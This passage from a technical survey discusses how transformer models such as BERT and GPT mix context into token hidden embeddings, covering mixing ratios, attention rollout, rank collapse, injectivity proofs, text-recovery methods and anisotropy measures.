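| The same, with normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

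The residual connection does the most to limit how much context is mixed in, because the vector it carries is much larger than the output of attention. Attention's output is small because the value and output maps shrink vectors somewhat in BERT-base, and because attention gives much of its weight to frequent tokens whose transformed vectors are short. The learned scaling in normalisation then reduces the context's share a little further. This share varies widely between tokens, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base. Larger models mix in less context per layer, with an average of 15% in BERT-large and 37% in the two-layer BERT-tiny.

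In BERT-base, the embeddings of frequent words mix in more context than those of rare words. This matches the gradient results, in which the embeddings of determiners and prepositions depended least on their own input tokens. The agreement is useful because the two methods rest on different principles. In the smaller BERT models, however, Kobayashi and colleagues found either no link between word frequency and context mixing or the opposite one.

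They connected the low ratio to token identifiability and suggested that BERT mixes in context gradually. Brunner and colleagues had found something similar when they looked up each layer's vectors in the layer before it. The lookup usually returned the right position even without a trained map, so a single layer changes a vector only slightly.

### From one layer to twelve

In later layers, the vector on the residual connection is already a mixture of the original token and its context, as *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) points out. If layer 8 preserves 80% of its input, it also preserves context that the first seven layers added. A low mixing ratio therefore does not mean that the original token dominates the last layer.

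Even if the mixing ratio in each layer is far below one half, the original vector can make up only a small share of the last hidden embedding after twelve layers. If each layer preserved 81.2% of what it received, the original vector would account for $0.812^{12}$, or about 8%, of that embedding. Using the figure that leaves out normalisation would give 5%. Both results are close to the 10.7% from the gradient method. The calculation is rough because it treats a ratio of lengths as a share and ignores the feed-forward steps.

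The calculation also ignores the part of a token that leaves its position and later returns. Suppose an input has two tokens, and in each layer each position keeps 0.8 of its own vector and takes 0.2 from the other. After two layers, the own share is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

The second term is the part that went to the other position in the first layer and came back in the second. A procedure called attention rollout accounts for all such paths by putting each layer's shares in a matrix and multiplying the matrices.

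In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) combined rollout with the vector lengths used by Kobayashi and colleagues. They added the normalisation at the end of each layer but left out the direct contribution of the feed-forward step. To check the result, they fine-tuned BERT on three classification tasks and ranked the input tokens by their influence on the opening marker, from which the model makes its decision. They compared this ranking with one based on the gradient of the decision multiplied by the input embedding. The multiplication avoids the objection that gradients ignore the size of the input.

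The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.72 and 0.78. On the film-review task, the last layer's map alone gave a correlation of 0.41, while multiplying the maps of all twelve layers gave 0.77. A per-layer measure is therefore a poor guide to how much each input token contributes to the final hidden embedding.

When Modarressi and colleagues included only the first of the two normalisations in each layer, as Kobayashi and colleagues had done, the correlations fell to between −0.21 and 0.08, which casts some doubt on the mixing ratio. They found that a few unusually large or small scaling weights in the first normalisation tend to have opposite counterparts in the second, so including only one distorts the result. The main finding about single layers does not depend on which normalisations are included, because the ratio was as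 low as 22.3% with none.

The feed-forward step cannot bring in another token, but its non-linear function can strengthen some parts of an existing mixture and weaken others. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) divides the step's output among the tokens and compares the ranking of their contributions before and after the step, measuring the change as 1 minus the rank correlation. In BERT-base, the average change was 0.21 for the feed-forward step and 0.27 for the normalisation that followed. The residual connection and normalisation around the feed-forward step partly cancelled its effect. A measure of mixing that leaves out the feed-forward step is therefore incomplete, but probably still useful.

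### Removing one token's contribution

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposes a method called Value Zeroing, which works by intervention. To find out how much position $i$ takes from token $j$ in a given layer, the researchers set the value vector of $j$ to zero in every head and recompute the layer's output. They leave the queries and keys alone, so the attention weights stay as they were. The score is the cosine distance between the new output and the original one:

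$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\ \tilde{x}_i\right)$$

The method covers the whole layer, including the feed-forward step. It does not measure how much a token contributes to its own output, because setting the token's value vector to zero removes only what the position gets by attending to itself and leaves the much larger residual vector in place. The method is better suited to ranking the other tokens in the context by their influence.

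No one knows the true amount of mixing, so the researchers tested their scores on sentences where a single word determines the answer. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", they replaced "do" with a blank, and the model had to choose between "do" and "does". It can get this right only by using "pictures". They judged each method by three tests:

- A good score should give most of the weight to the word that settles the answer. Value Zeroing did this better than the other measures of mixing in every layer, while raw attention weights did worse than random numbers.
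- In layers where the score gives that word more weight, a probe should find it easier to tell from the blank's hidden embedding whether the answer is singular or plural. The correlation across layers was 0.65 for Value Zeroing and 0.12 for the vectors behind the mixing ratio. For the gradient of the answer multiplied by the vector at each layer, it was −0.96.
- Scores combined over all layers should match the loss of confidence in the right answer when the researchers blank out each word. Value Zeroing had the highest correlation, but it was only 0.26.

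The figure of −0.96 is little evidence against Hidden Token Attribution, although the researchers conclude from it that gradients are unreliable for analysing individual layers. The gradient in the second test runs from a layer up to the model's answer, so it measures what the remaining layers still take from "pictures", while the probe measures what the earlier layers have already taken. One should therefore fall as the other rises. Hidden Token Attribution runs from the input up to a layer, so it covers the same part of the network as the probe.

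The third test shows how much a validation result depends on what the method is compared with. GlobEnc had matched gradient-based rankings closely, but its correlation with the effect of blanking out words was −0.01. ALTI reached 0.17 on the same test. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, had reported that ALTI, their own method, gave more faithful explanations than gradients. The tasks differed between these studies, which may account for some of the disagreement. All the tests checked whether a method ranks the context words correctly, usually for one special position. None checked an own share, so a method could do well on them while misjudging how much of the embedding is context.

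### Decoder models

Much less is known about the own share in decoders such as GPT. The 2023 analysis of feed-forward steps found that in GPT-2 these steps changed the ranking of contributions by 0.15 on average and normalisation changed it by 0.38, but neither number measures the own share.

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared the two main kinds of measure in newer decoders. For each input token, they summed the size of its gradients over all output positions and compared the total with the attention the token receives, weighted by the length of the vector each head writes from it. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average rank correlation over 85 documents was 0.635. It was 0.534 without length weighting, and almost zero when the two measures came from different documents. The two measures therefore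 give fairly similar rankings of which tokens have the most influence.

The gradient totals were also similar from model to model. Across 16 models from six families, the correlation between each model's ranking and the consensus of the others averaged 0.772. However, these totals combine a token's effect on its own position with its effect on all later positions, so they do not show how much of a hidden embedding comes from its own token.

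Two other recent methods have a similar limit. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) measures how much each input token influences the final hidden embedding at the position where the model predicts the next token. It can restrict the gradient to one property of that prediction, such as the model's confidence. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the output for a given text as a matrix applied to the input embeddings. This approach multiplies by the inputs, so it avoids the main objection to a bare gradient norm, and a researcher could use it to calculate own shares.

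No one seems to have published a layer-by-layer own share for a current decoder. Such a measurement would need a different baseline from BERT's. A token in a decoder receives context only from earlier tokens, so the first token has an own share of 100% at every layer, and the second can receive context from only one other token. If each position drew equally on all the tokens available to it, the average own share in a text of 58 tokens would be 8%, compared with 1.7% in BERT. An own share of 10.7% in a decoder would therefore indicate hardly any preference for the original token.

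### Adding lengths and adding vectors

The gradient method and the mixing ratio also disagree after layer 1, where the gradient method gives a token's own share as 30.6% and the mixing ratio suggests somewhat under 80%. No earlier mixing has built up at that point, so the number of layers cannot explain the difference.

Part of the reason may be how the two methods add up the context. Hidden Token Attribution measures the size of each token's influence separately and then adds the sizes. The mixing ratio adds the tokens' contribution vectors first and then measures the length of the sum, so contributions in different directions give a smaller total. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a combined length of 2 by the first method and about 1.41 by the second.

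With 57 other tokens, the difference becomes large. Suppose that each contributes a vector of length 1 and that all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. Their lengths add up to 57, but the length of their sum is $\sqrt{57}$, or about 7.5. An own share of 30.6% then implies an own vector of length 25, and the mixing ratio would be

$$\frac{7.5}{7.5 + 25} \approx 23\%$$

This is close to what Kobayashi and colleagues measured for an average layer. After layer 12, the original token's share of 10.7% implies that its own vector has length 6.8. By the second way of counting, the token would make up about 47% of the hidden embedding, almost as much as all the context.

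Real contributions are neither equal nor exactly perpendicular, and a gradient is not the same as a contribution. If all the context vectors pointed the same way, nothing would cancel and the token's own share would stay at 10.7%. The calculation still gives the measurement explanation considerable support. A token whose own share is a tenth can still be by far the largest single component of its hidden embedding. A lookup that chooses only among the tokens of the same input may need little more than that.

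How the other tokens' contributions are added up does not affect the cases where another token outweighs the original, because those cases compare only two individual tokens. Multiplying each gradient by its input embedding could change which of the two contributes more, but no one appears to have repeated Brunner and colleagues' count this way. Unless a recount removed most of these cases, nearly a quarter of BERT's tokens would remain recoverable for some reason other than the size of their own contribution.

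## Mathematical results on mixing and recoverability

Simple algebra shows how far closeness in meaning could keep a token recoverable when another token outweighs it. Theorems also show that attention alone would make all the tokens of a text alike, but that a complete decoder almost never gives two different texts exactly the same vector.

### A mixture of two words

Suppose that a hidden embedding is just a weighted sum of two token vectors. (This model is an invented illustration, not a published result.)

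$$h = a\,x + b\,y$$

Here $x$ is the token's own vector, $y$ is the vector of a context word, and $a$ and $b$ are their shares. Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine similarity is $r$. All candidates have the same length, so a lookup can compare them with $h$ by dot product. The two dot products are

$$h \cdot x = a + br, \qquad h \cdot y = ar + b$$

so the lead of $x$ over $y$ is $(a-b)(1-r)$. An unrelated word whose vector is perpendicular to both has a dot product of 0 with $h$, so the lead of $x$ over that word is $a + br$. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, the leads are as follows:

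| Cosine similarity of the two words | Lead over the context word | Lead over an unrelated word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.88 |

If related words have similar vectors, mixing "coffee" into "cup" makes the lookup less likely to return "Tuesday" and more likely to return "coffee" after a small disturbance.

The word with the larger share still has the lead, however close the two words are. With the shares swapped, the lead of $x$ over $y$ is −0.20 for unrelated words and −0.06 for related ones.

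A third word can change which word the lookup returns. Let $x$ have a share of 0.35, $y$ a share of 0.40 and a further context word $w$ a share of 0.25, where $w$ has a cosine similarity of 0.7 to $x$ and $y$ is perpendicular to both. The dot products with $h$ are then 0.525 for $x$, 0.495 for $w$ and 0.400 for $y$, so the lookup correctly returns $x$ even though $y$ has a larger share. Closeness could therefore explain why some outweighed tokens in BERT are still recovered, but only where the rest of the context resembles the token more than it resembles the token with the largest share.

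### Context that passes through a linear map

A matrix $M$ can stand for the value and output maps that transform a neighbour's vector in a real layer:

$$h = a\,x + b\,My$$

Now a trained linear map $L$ may be able to remove the context. If $L$ sends every vector that $M$ can produce to zero, it removes the context completely, whatever the size of $b$. When $a$ is fixed, some such map still separates two candidates $x$ and $x'$ as long as $x - x'$ is not a vector that $M$ can produce.

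For example, let $x = (1, 0, 0)$ and $y = (0, 1, 0)$, and suppose that $M$ turns every vector into a multiple of $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and turns $y$ into exactly that vector. With shares of 0.3 and 0.7, the hidden embedding is

$$h = (0.3,\ 0.42,\ 0.56)$$

An untrained lookup returns $y$ because the dot product of $y$ with $h$ is 0.42, while that of $x$ with $h$ is 0.3. If $L$ subtracts three quarters of the third coordinate from the second and then drops the third, it turns $h$ into $(0.3, 0)$, $x$ into $(1, 0)$ and $y$ into $(0, 1)$. After $L$ is applied, the lookup returns $x$, however large the context's share is.

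Once a map has removed the context, closeness in meaning no longer helps identify $x$, because the context no longer adds to the lead of $x$ over unrelated words. If the map leaves the angles between token vectors unchanged, $x$ leads an unrelated candidate by $a$ and a related one by $a(1-r)$, so similarity only makes related words harder to tell apart. The separate-directions explanation therefore does not need related words to be close, and works slightly better if they are not.

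Complete removal requires directions that the context never reaches. A single attention head in BERT-base can write into at most 64 of the 768 dimensions, but the twelve heads of one layer can together fill all of them. A trained map then has to compromise. Suppose that along some direction the token's contribution varies with variance $S$ and the context's with variance $C$, and that the two are uncorrelated. If the directions do not interact, the map with the smallest squared error keeps a fraction

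$$\frac{S}{S + C}$$

of the token's component in that direction. Where the token varies nine times as much as the context, the map keeps 90%, and in the opposite case it keeps 10%. It relies mainly on the directions that context disturbs least, which would fit the trained recovery maps for BERT, where a map from the last layer also worked on earlier ones. In a real network the task is harder than this, because the attention weights change with every input and the feed-forward steps are not linear, so one map has to cope with many different mixtures.

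### Attention without the rest of the network

In a network made only of attention, each layer would average the vectors of the text and apply a linear map to the result. Repeated averaging removes the differences between the vectors. For example, if each of two positions keeps 0.8 of its own vector and takes 0.2 of the other's, each layer shrinks the difference between them to 0.6 of its previous size, and only 0.2% of it remains after twelve layers.

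Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that the loss can be much faster. They wrote the vectors of a text as the rows of a matrix $X$ and subtracted the single vector that best approximates all the rows. What is left, $\mathrm{res}(X)$, measures how much the tokens still differ. For $L$ layers of $H$ heads each, they showed that

$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X^L) \rVert \le \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \lVert \mathrm{res}(X) \rVert^{3^L}$$

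where $\beta$ is a bound on the size of the weight matrices and $d$ is the dimension of the queries and keys. If the fraction in brackets equals 1 and the tokens start with a difference of 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. The speed comes from a feedback effect. As the vectors become more alike, their queries and keys do too, so all positions attend to the text in nearly the same way and receive nearly the same average. Mathematicians call a matrix with identical rows a matrix of rank one, hence the name rank collapse.

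The bound guarantees a collapse only if the weights and the initial differences are small enough. To see whether it happens more widely, Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from BERT and two related models, ALBERT and XLNet, and ran them on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. The differences between tokens vanished rapidly in all three, both before and after training. Keeping the feed-forward steps did not seem to help. The researchers caution that this is not a fair test of those steps, because their inputs were quite unlike those in training.

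With residual connections, information can skip any layer, so the output is a sum over all possible routes through the network, including one that bypasses attention entirely and leaves the input unchanged. Dong and colleagues proved that infinitely many settings of the weights then keep the differences between token vectors at least as large as they were at the start, at any depth. This shows that collapse is avoidable, but not that trained models avoid it. The measurements on BERT are partial evidence that they do, since in each layer the residual connection carries a much larger vector than attention adds.

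The feed-forward steps can slow the collapse by enlarging small differences between vectors. Layer normalisation has no effect in this analysis, since rescaling identical vectors does not separate them.

Rank collapse makes distance harder to interpret as a sign of meaning. Averaging pulls token embeddings together regardless of what the tokens mean, so two words in one sentence can end up close just because their embeddings include information from the same context.

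### Different texts get different vectors

Even a strong collapse usually leaves tiny differences, and mathematically a tiny difference is enough to identify an input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that decoders are almost always injective, meaning that any two different texts give different hidden embeddings at the last position.

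It may seem surprising that a single vector can distinguish so many texts, but even a single number can hold two digits. Let $x$ and $y$ be digits from 0 to 9, and store them as

$$h = \theta x + y$$

Suppose two digits $a$ and $b$ are mixed into the single number $\theta a + b$. If $\theta = 0.6$, the pairs (5, 0) and (0, 3) both give 3, so the original pair can't be recovered. Such collisions happen only when $\theta$ is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are whole numbers no larger than 9. There are only a few dozen such fractions between 0 and 1, so a random number in that range avoids them with probability one, and all 100 pairs then give different results. Both digits can then be recovered even though they are fully mixed in one dimension, with no separate directions and no similarity between them.

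The theorem for decoders rests on four assumptions:

- The vocabulary is finite and texts have a maximum length.
- Every component of the model is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it exactly near every point. The common activation function GELU qualifies, while ReLU, which has a kink at zero, does not.
- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

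With $r(s; \theta_T)$ for the last hidden embedding of text $s$ after $T$ training steps, it then holds with probability one that

$$s \ne s' \implies r(s; \theta_T) \ne r(s'; \theta_T)$$

The proof generalises the example with digits:

1. Take two different texts and treat the squared distance between their last hidden embeddings as a function of the model's weights. A decoder combines sums, products, exponentials and other real-analytic operations, so this function is real-analytic too.
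2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper, which has no area.
3. The distance is not zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that separate the two texts. If the last tokens differ, the network can simply pass on the last input embedding. If the texts differ earlier, one head at the last position can attend almost entirely to the first difference.
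4. There are finitely many pairs of texts, so the weights that cause a collision for any pair still form a set without volume. Random initial weights miss it with probability one.
5. A gradient-descent step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set that has none. Training therefore doesn't create collisions.

One can still deliberately build a model with collisions, for instance by giving two tokens the same vector. The theorem also does not cover rounding, because rounding is not smooth.

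Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer. For each layer, either some pair of texts collides under every possible setting of the weights, or almost no setting produces a collision. Von Strauss notes that the proof does not cover training with clipped gradients or low-precision arithmetic, both of which are common in practice.

In a decoder, the hidden embedding at any position depends only on the text up to that point, so the theorem applies at every position. The hidden embedding of "river" in "the bank of the river" therefore determines all five tokens. Feucht and colleagues found token erasure in Llama models, where their probes could no longer recover certain tokens from the hidden embedding. In exact arithmetic, the hidden embedding still determines those tokens, so erasure would mean that the information is still present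 but the probes can't access it.

The theorem does not cover BERT, whose attention runs in both directions. A similar argument might work for encoders, but Nikolaou and colleagues do not give one.

### Testing for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They drew 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and a set of Python programs, and compared the last hidden embeddings of all pairs, about 5 billion comparisons. They would have counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision, and they found none in any model or layer. The smallest distances in four of the models were:

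| Model | After the first layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Hidden embeddings in such models grow longer from layer to layer, and longer vectors lie further apart even if the angles between them stay the same. This table therefore does not show that texts become easier to distinguish with depth. Von Strauss found that the distances remained roughly stable across layers when divided by the average length of the vectors. That study used Llama and Qwen models and measured the distance from each text to its nearest neighbour, using the closest 1% of texts.

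Five billion pairs are still a tiny part of all possible pairs, so Nikolaou and colleagues added a more demanding test. They took the ten texts whose hidden embeddings lay closest to those of other texts, appended each vocabulary token in turn to each text, and compared the results in GPT-2 and a small Gemma model. They report over 343 billion pairs and again no collision. Gemma's vocabulary allows about 34 billion pairs of tokens, and the reported total is ten times that, one set for each text, so they apparently compared only continuations of the same text. If so, each comparison changed only the last token, and the test directly checked whether every possible last token gives a different hidden embedding in the same context.

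### Recovering a whole text

The theorem guarantees that a hidden embedding determines the text but gives no method for recovering it. Nikolaou and colleagues provide one, called SIPIT, which requires the model itself and the hidden embeddings at all positions of one layer. SIPIT recovers the text from left to right. It runs candidates for the first token through the model until one reproduces the first hidden embedding, then keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. It tries each token in the vocabulary at most once per position, and in practice it tries far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

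In GPT-2, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 texts of 20 tokens each. It took 28 seconds per text on average, compared with over an hour when it tried candidates in random order. It also recovered every token of 50 shorter texts in each of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both with weights rounded to four bits, trying only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

The two-word model explains why heavy mixing doesn't get in the way. SIPIT already knows the context $y$ when it looks for $x$, so it can compute $ax' + by$ for each candidate $x'$ and compare the result with $h$. The difference is

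$$(ax + by) - (ax' + by) = a(x - x')$$

and the context has dropped out. Even a token with a very small share is recoverable, whether or not it is related to its neighbours. (In a real model the attention weights also depend on the candidate, so the context does not cancel exactly.) A lookup that lacks the context has no such advantage, which is why perfect recovery by SIPIT does not settle how an ordinary lookup or probe succeeds.

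SIPIT completely recovered all 100 texts, including about ten that consisted of random tokens. If the closeness explanation is correct, random lists should be harder to recover, but these results can't test that because there were no failures to compare.

The theorem also doesn't depend on what words mean. It holds for a model with random weights that has learned nothing about language, and it would still hold if someone shuffled a model's token vectors so that "cup" received the vector of "Tuesday". Injectivity is compatible with every arrangement of related and unrelated words, and with all four explanations of the puzzle.

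Słowikowski and Majewski's search is slower but gives more insight into errors. For each position, they adjusted a free vector until the model's output matched the target, then replaced it with a real token from the nearest candidates. With 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidates, they recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts exactly from GPT-2. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, a fifth of the vocabulary, they recovered 97.5%.

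They could also detect a failure without seeing the original text. A correct token reproduced the target hidden embedding almost perfectly. After a wrong token, the accumulated error grew to about ten billion times that of a correct reconstruction by the end of the text. So even the function words behind most of the errors produced clearly different hidden embeddings. The search confused these words because their input vectors were crowded together, much as a high $r$ between two candidates narrows the lead in the two-word model.

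### Distinct but hard to tell apart

Two different vectors can be too close for any practical method to separate. If $\theta$ in the example with digits is 0.601 instead of 0.6, the pairs (5, 0) and (0, 3) give 3.005 and 3. These values no longer collide, but both round to 3.0.

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that some texts become indistinguishable in this sense as they grow longer. They compared a text with a copy whose last token is repeated. If the influence of position fades with distance, the last hidden embeddings of the two texts move arbitrarily close together, because one more token hardly changes an average over thousands. In Gemma 7B, a row of about 50 ones and the same row with an extra one had hidden embeddings that were almost identical to machine precision. Varying the digits delayed the effect, and adding a comma after every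 third digit kept the embeddings apart.

This does not contradict the injectivity theorem, since the vectors approach each other without becoming equal. It also has little bearing on token identifiability, because both texts end in the same token. The last hidden embedding loses the number of tokens before it, not the identity of the token at its own position.

Barbero and colleagues derived a more general upper limit on how much an input token can influence the last hidden embedding. The limit adds up all the routes by which attention can carry the token forward, and tokens near the start of the text have the most routes. A token with many routes may still have little influence, because this is only an upper limit. The derivation also treats the attention weights as fixed.

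How much rounding a model can tolerate depends on the smallest distance $m$ between any two of its hidden embeddings. Von Strauss shows that the embeddings stay distinct if each moves by less than $m/2$. If they move by $m/2$, the two closest could meet at the point halfway between them. Similarly, SIPIT tolerates any error smaller than half the distance between the closest candidates.

Von Strauss then rounded the hidden embeddings of several models. At 8 bits per component there were still no collisions, but at 4 bits 1,713 pairs of texts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in deep layers. The rounding used 16 evenly spaced levels across the full range of each layer, so a few very large components would have made the steps too coarse for all the others. Without rounding, pairs closer than 0.01 appeared only in shallow layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions at 4 bits,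 but they had rounded the models' weights, which gives a slightly different model rather than merging nearby hidden embeddings.

A lack of room is not what makes vectors collide. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) gives an upper limit for the number of inputs that a transformer can distinguish with a precision of $\varepsilon$:

$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}$$

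Here $r$ is the largest length of an input vector, $d$ its dimension and $m$ the number of tokens. Even if the precision is as coarse as $r$, the limit for a single vector of 768 components is $3^{768}$, a number with 367 digits. BERT has to distinguish only 30,000 tokens, but whether it can do so depends on where training has placed the vectors, which cannot be determined by counting.

### Directions that separate texts

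If texts differed mainly along a few directions, those directions would be an obvious place to look for token identity. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) compares the directions that separate texts with those that affect the model's prediction. In the middle layer of each of ten decoders with 124 million to 14.8 billion parameters, Bell identified the 128 directions in which a small change has the greatest effect on the next-token loss, then measured how much of the distance between neighbouring texts remained when only those directions were kept.

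For 128 random directions out of $d$, the expected fraction is about $\sqrt{128/d}$, which is 41% for GPT-2 (768 dimensions) and 18% for Mistral-7B (4,096). The measured fractions followed this formula closely, so the directions to which the prediction is most sensitive separate texts no better than random ones. This suggests that differences between texts are spread widely across the space. However, Bell compared whole texts, not the same token in different contexts, so the identity of a single token could still have its own directions.

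Sensitivity was also a poor guide to which directions the model uses. Bell found that removing the 128 sensitive directions from Mistral-7B's hidden embeddings barely changed the predicted probabilities, while keeping only those directions made the prediction break down. Gradient-based measures of mixing share this weakness. But the pattern was reversed in GPT-2 models. For the largest models, Bell estimated the directions from only 200 texts, too few to give the same result on both halves of the sample.

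Bell mainly studied whether noise can protect the privacy of stored hidden embeddings. An inversion method exactly recovered 94% of the text beginnings from clean GPT-2 embeddings, but none after Bell added noise, with more of it in the components that matter less for prediction. Bell describes SIPIT as recovering a text from a single hidden embedding, but Nikolaou and colleagues assume access to the embeddings at all positions and leave efficient recovery from the last one to future work. The theorem shows that one embedding is enough in principle, but nobody seems to have a practical method with the same guarantee.

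### How the trace of earlier text fades

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how long the beginning of a text affects later hidden embeddings. Xiang gave a decoder two different prompts followed by the same continuation. At each later position the token and the text since the prompt are identical in both runs, so any difference between the hidden embeddings must come from the prompt. The difference shrank approximately as a power of the distance $t$ from the prompt:

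$$\text{difference} \propto t^{-\alpha}$$

Beyond the first layers, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models. When $\alpha$ is 0.6, the difference falls by a third each time the distance doubles, so at the 1,024th token it is about 8% of its size at the 16th. The hidden embedding of a late token therefore contains little of the distant context. This fits the finding that BERT's hidden embeddings draw most of their context from nearby words.

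Xiang also proved that the difference must eventually fall almost as fast as $1/t$, provided that attention scores stay bounded and the vectors do not become too small before normalisation. The main reason is that the prompt stays the same length while the text grows, so its share of attention shrinks. Later tokens can pass on information they have taken in from the prompt, but in the proof this slows the decay only slightly. For trained models, the bound is too loose to be predictive at the lengths Xiang measured, so the values of $\alpha$ are empirical results.

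Untrained models retained the prompt for longer, with $\alpha$ between about 0.2 and 0.5. In Pythia-160m, a small model with published training snapshots, the faster decay began within the first billion training tokens, as the model learned to pass on less of the prompt through later tokens. Training thus reduces one kind of context mixing. The decay does not require knowledge of meaning, since it also occurs in models with random weights, where shuffling the sentences of the continuation changed $\alpha$ by no more than 0.01. In trained models, however, the rate depends on which text follows the prompt.

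## Measuring distance between hidden embeddings, layer by layer

In the middle layers of some recent models, the hidden embeddings of two tokens picked at random have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Researchers call this crowding of vectors into a few directions anisotropy. Because of it, one can infer little about meaning from a raw cosine similarity without knowing what is normal for that layer of that model. For example, a similarity of 0.9 between "cup" and "coffee" would be lower than that of a random pair in those layers, so it would not show that the model treats the two words as close in meaning.

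### A baseline from random pairs

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured BERT-base, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model that passes information along a sentence word by word instead of using attention. The test sentences contained many of the same words in different contexts. For a word $w$ with $n$ occurrences, whose hidden embeddings after layer $\ell$ are $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the self-similarity is the average cosine between all pairs:

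$$\mathrm{SelfSim}_\ell(w) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k \neq j}\cos(h_j, h_k)$$

A word's self-similarity in a layer is the average cosine between its embeddings in different contexts. It is 1 if context has no effect on the word. To allow for anisotropy, Ethayarajh subtracted the average cosine between randomly chosen words in the same layer. For example, if a word's self-similarity is 0.95 and random words average 0.99, two uses of the word are, on average, less alike than two unrelated words.

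In GPT-2, the baseline cosine between random words averaged about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose to nearly 1 in the last layer. In BERT, it also tended to rise with depth, although it was higher in the second-to-last layer than in the last.

After the subtraction, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. In GPT-2's last layer, two uses of the same word were barely more alike than two random words. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had the lowest self-similarity even though they have few distinct senses, so the variety of contexts a word appears in seems to affect its self-similarity more than its number of meanings does.

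This seems to count against the word-region explanation, at least in GPT-2, but self-similarity tests that explanation only indirectly. A word's region can grow without overlapping any other. Comparing a word with random words is also an easy test, because the region of "cup" has to stay separate from that of "mug" as well as from that of "Tuesday".

### Words in the same sentence

If attention simply blended the words of a sentence, their vectors should converge. Ethayarajh tested this with intra-sentence similarity, the average cosine between each word's vector and the mean vector $\bar{h}$ of its sentence:

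$$\mathrm{IntraSim}_\ell(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \cos(\bar{h}, h_i)$$

Ethayarajh subtracted a random-pair baseline from the similarity between words in the same sentence. The adjusted similarity rose with depth in ELMo, mostly fell but stayed positive in BERT, and was close to zero in most layers of GPT-2. Ethayarajh concluded that BERT gives each word a context-specific vector without making the words of a sentence alike.

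The baseline doesn't quite match the measure, though. Each word contributes to the mean of its own sentence, which raises its cosine to that mean. If $n$ vectors have equal length and every pair has cosine $r$, the cosine of each vector to their mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}}$$

Suppose the words in a ten-word sentence are no more alike than random words. Their similarity score is 0.53 when the baseline $r$ is 0.2 and 0.74 when $r$ is 0.5, so subtracting the baseline leaves 0.33 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. The adjusted similarity can therefore be positive without any convergence, and it can fall from layer to layer just because anisotropy rises. This may partly explain BERT's decline.

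GPT-2's result is lower than expected by chance, since random words with a cosine of 0.6 should score about 0.2 above the baseline. This calculation assumes that the word vectors have equal lengths, but a single very long vector could pull a sentence's mean away from the other words.

*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) provides more direct evidence by examining Llama models altered so that each position could also attend to later ones. In the deeper layers of several of these models, the vectors for words in the same sentence became more similar. This resembles rank collapse, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors for a text's tokens similar regardless of their meaning.

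### Could one fixed vector replace all the others?

Ethayarajh's third measure, maximum explainable variance, asks how well a single direction accounts for all the uses of a word. One puts the hidden embeddings of its occurrences into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which record how strongly the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and computes

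$$\mathrm{MEV}_\ell(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

Ethayarajh again subtracted a baseline computed from random words. The average was below 5% in every layer of all three models, so Ethayarajh concluded that a fixed vector would be a poor replacement for contextual ones.

That conclusion doesn't follow if the calculation first subtracted the word's mean vector, as principal component analysis normally does. It appears to have done so, because for vectors of similar length, the formula as written cannot give much less than their average cosine. That would be at least 60% in GPT-2's middle layers, but Ethayarajh reports about 30% before subtracting the baseline. With the mean removed, the measure depends on the shape of the cloud of uses but not on its size. A tiny cloud spread evenly over 768 dimensions would score 0.13%, even though one fixed vector could closely approximate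 every use. The low values are therefore compatible with tight word regions.

### One large coordinate

Subtracting a baseline corrects the level of a cosine but can't restore differences that anisotropy has compressed. In an invented example, the vectors for "cup" (10, 2, 1), "mug" (10, 1, 2) and "Tuesday" (10, −2, −1) share a large first coordinate.

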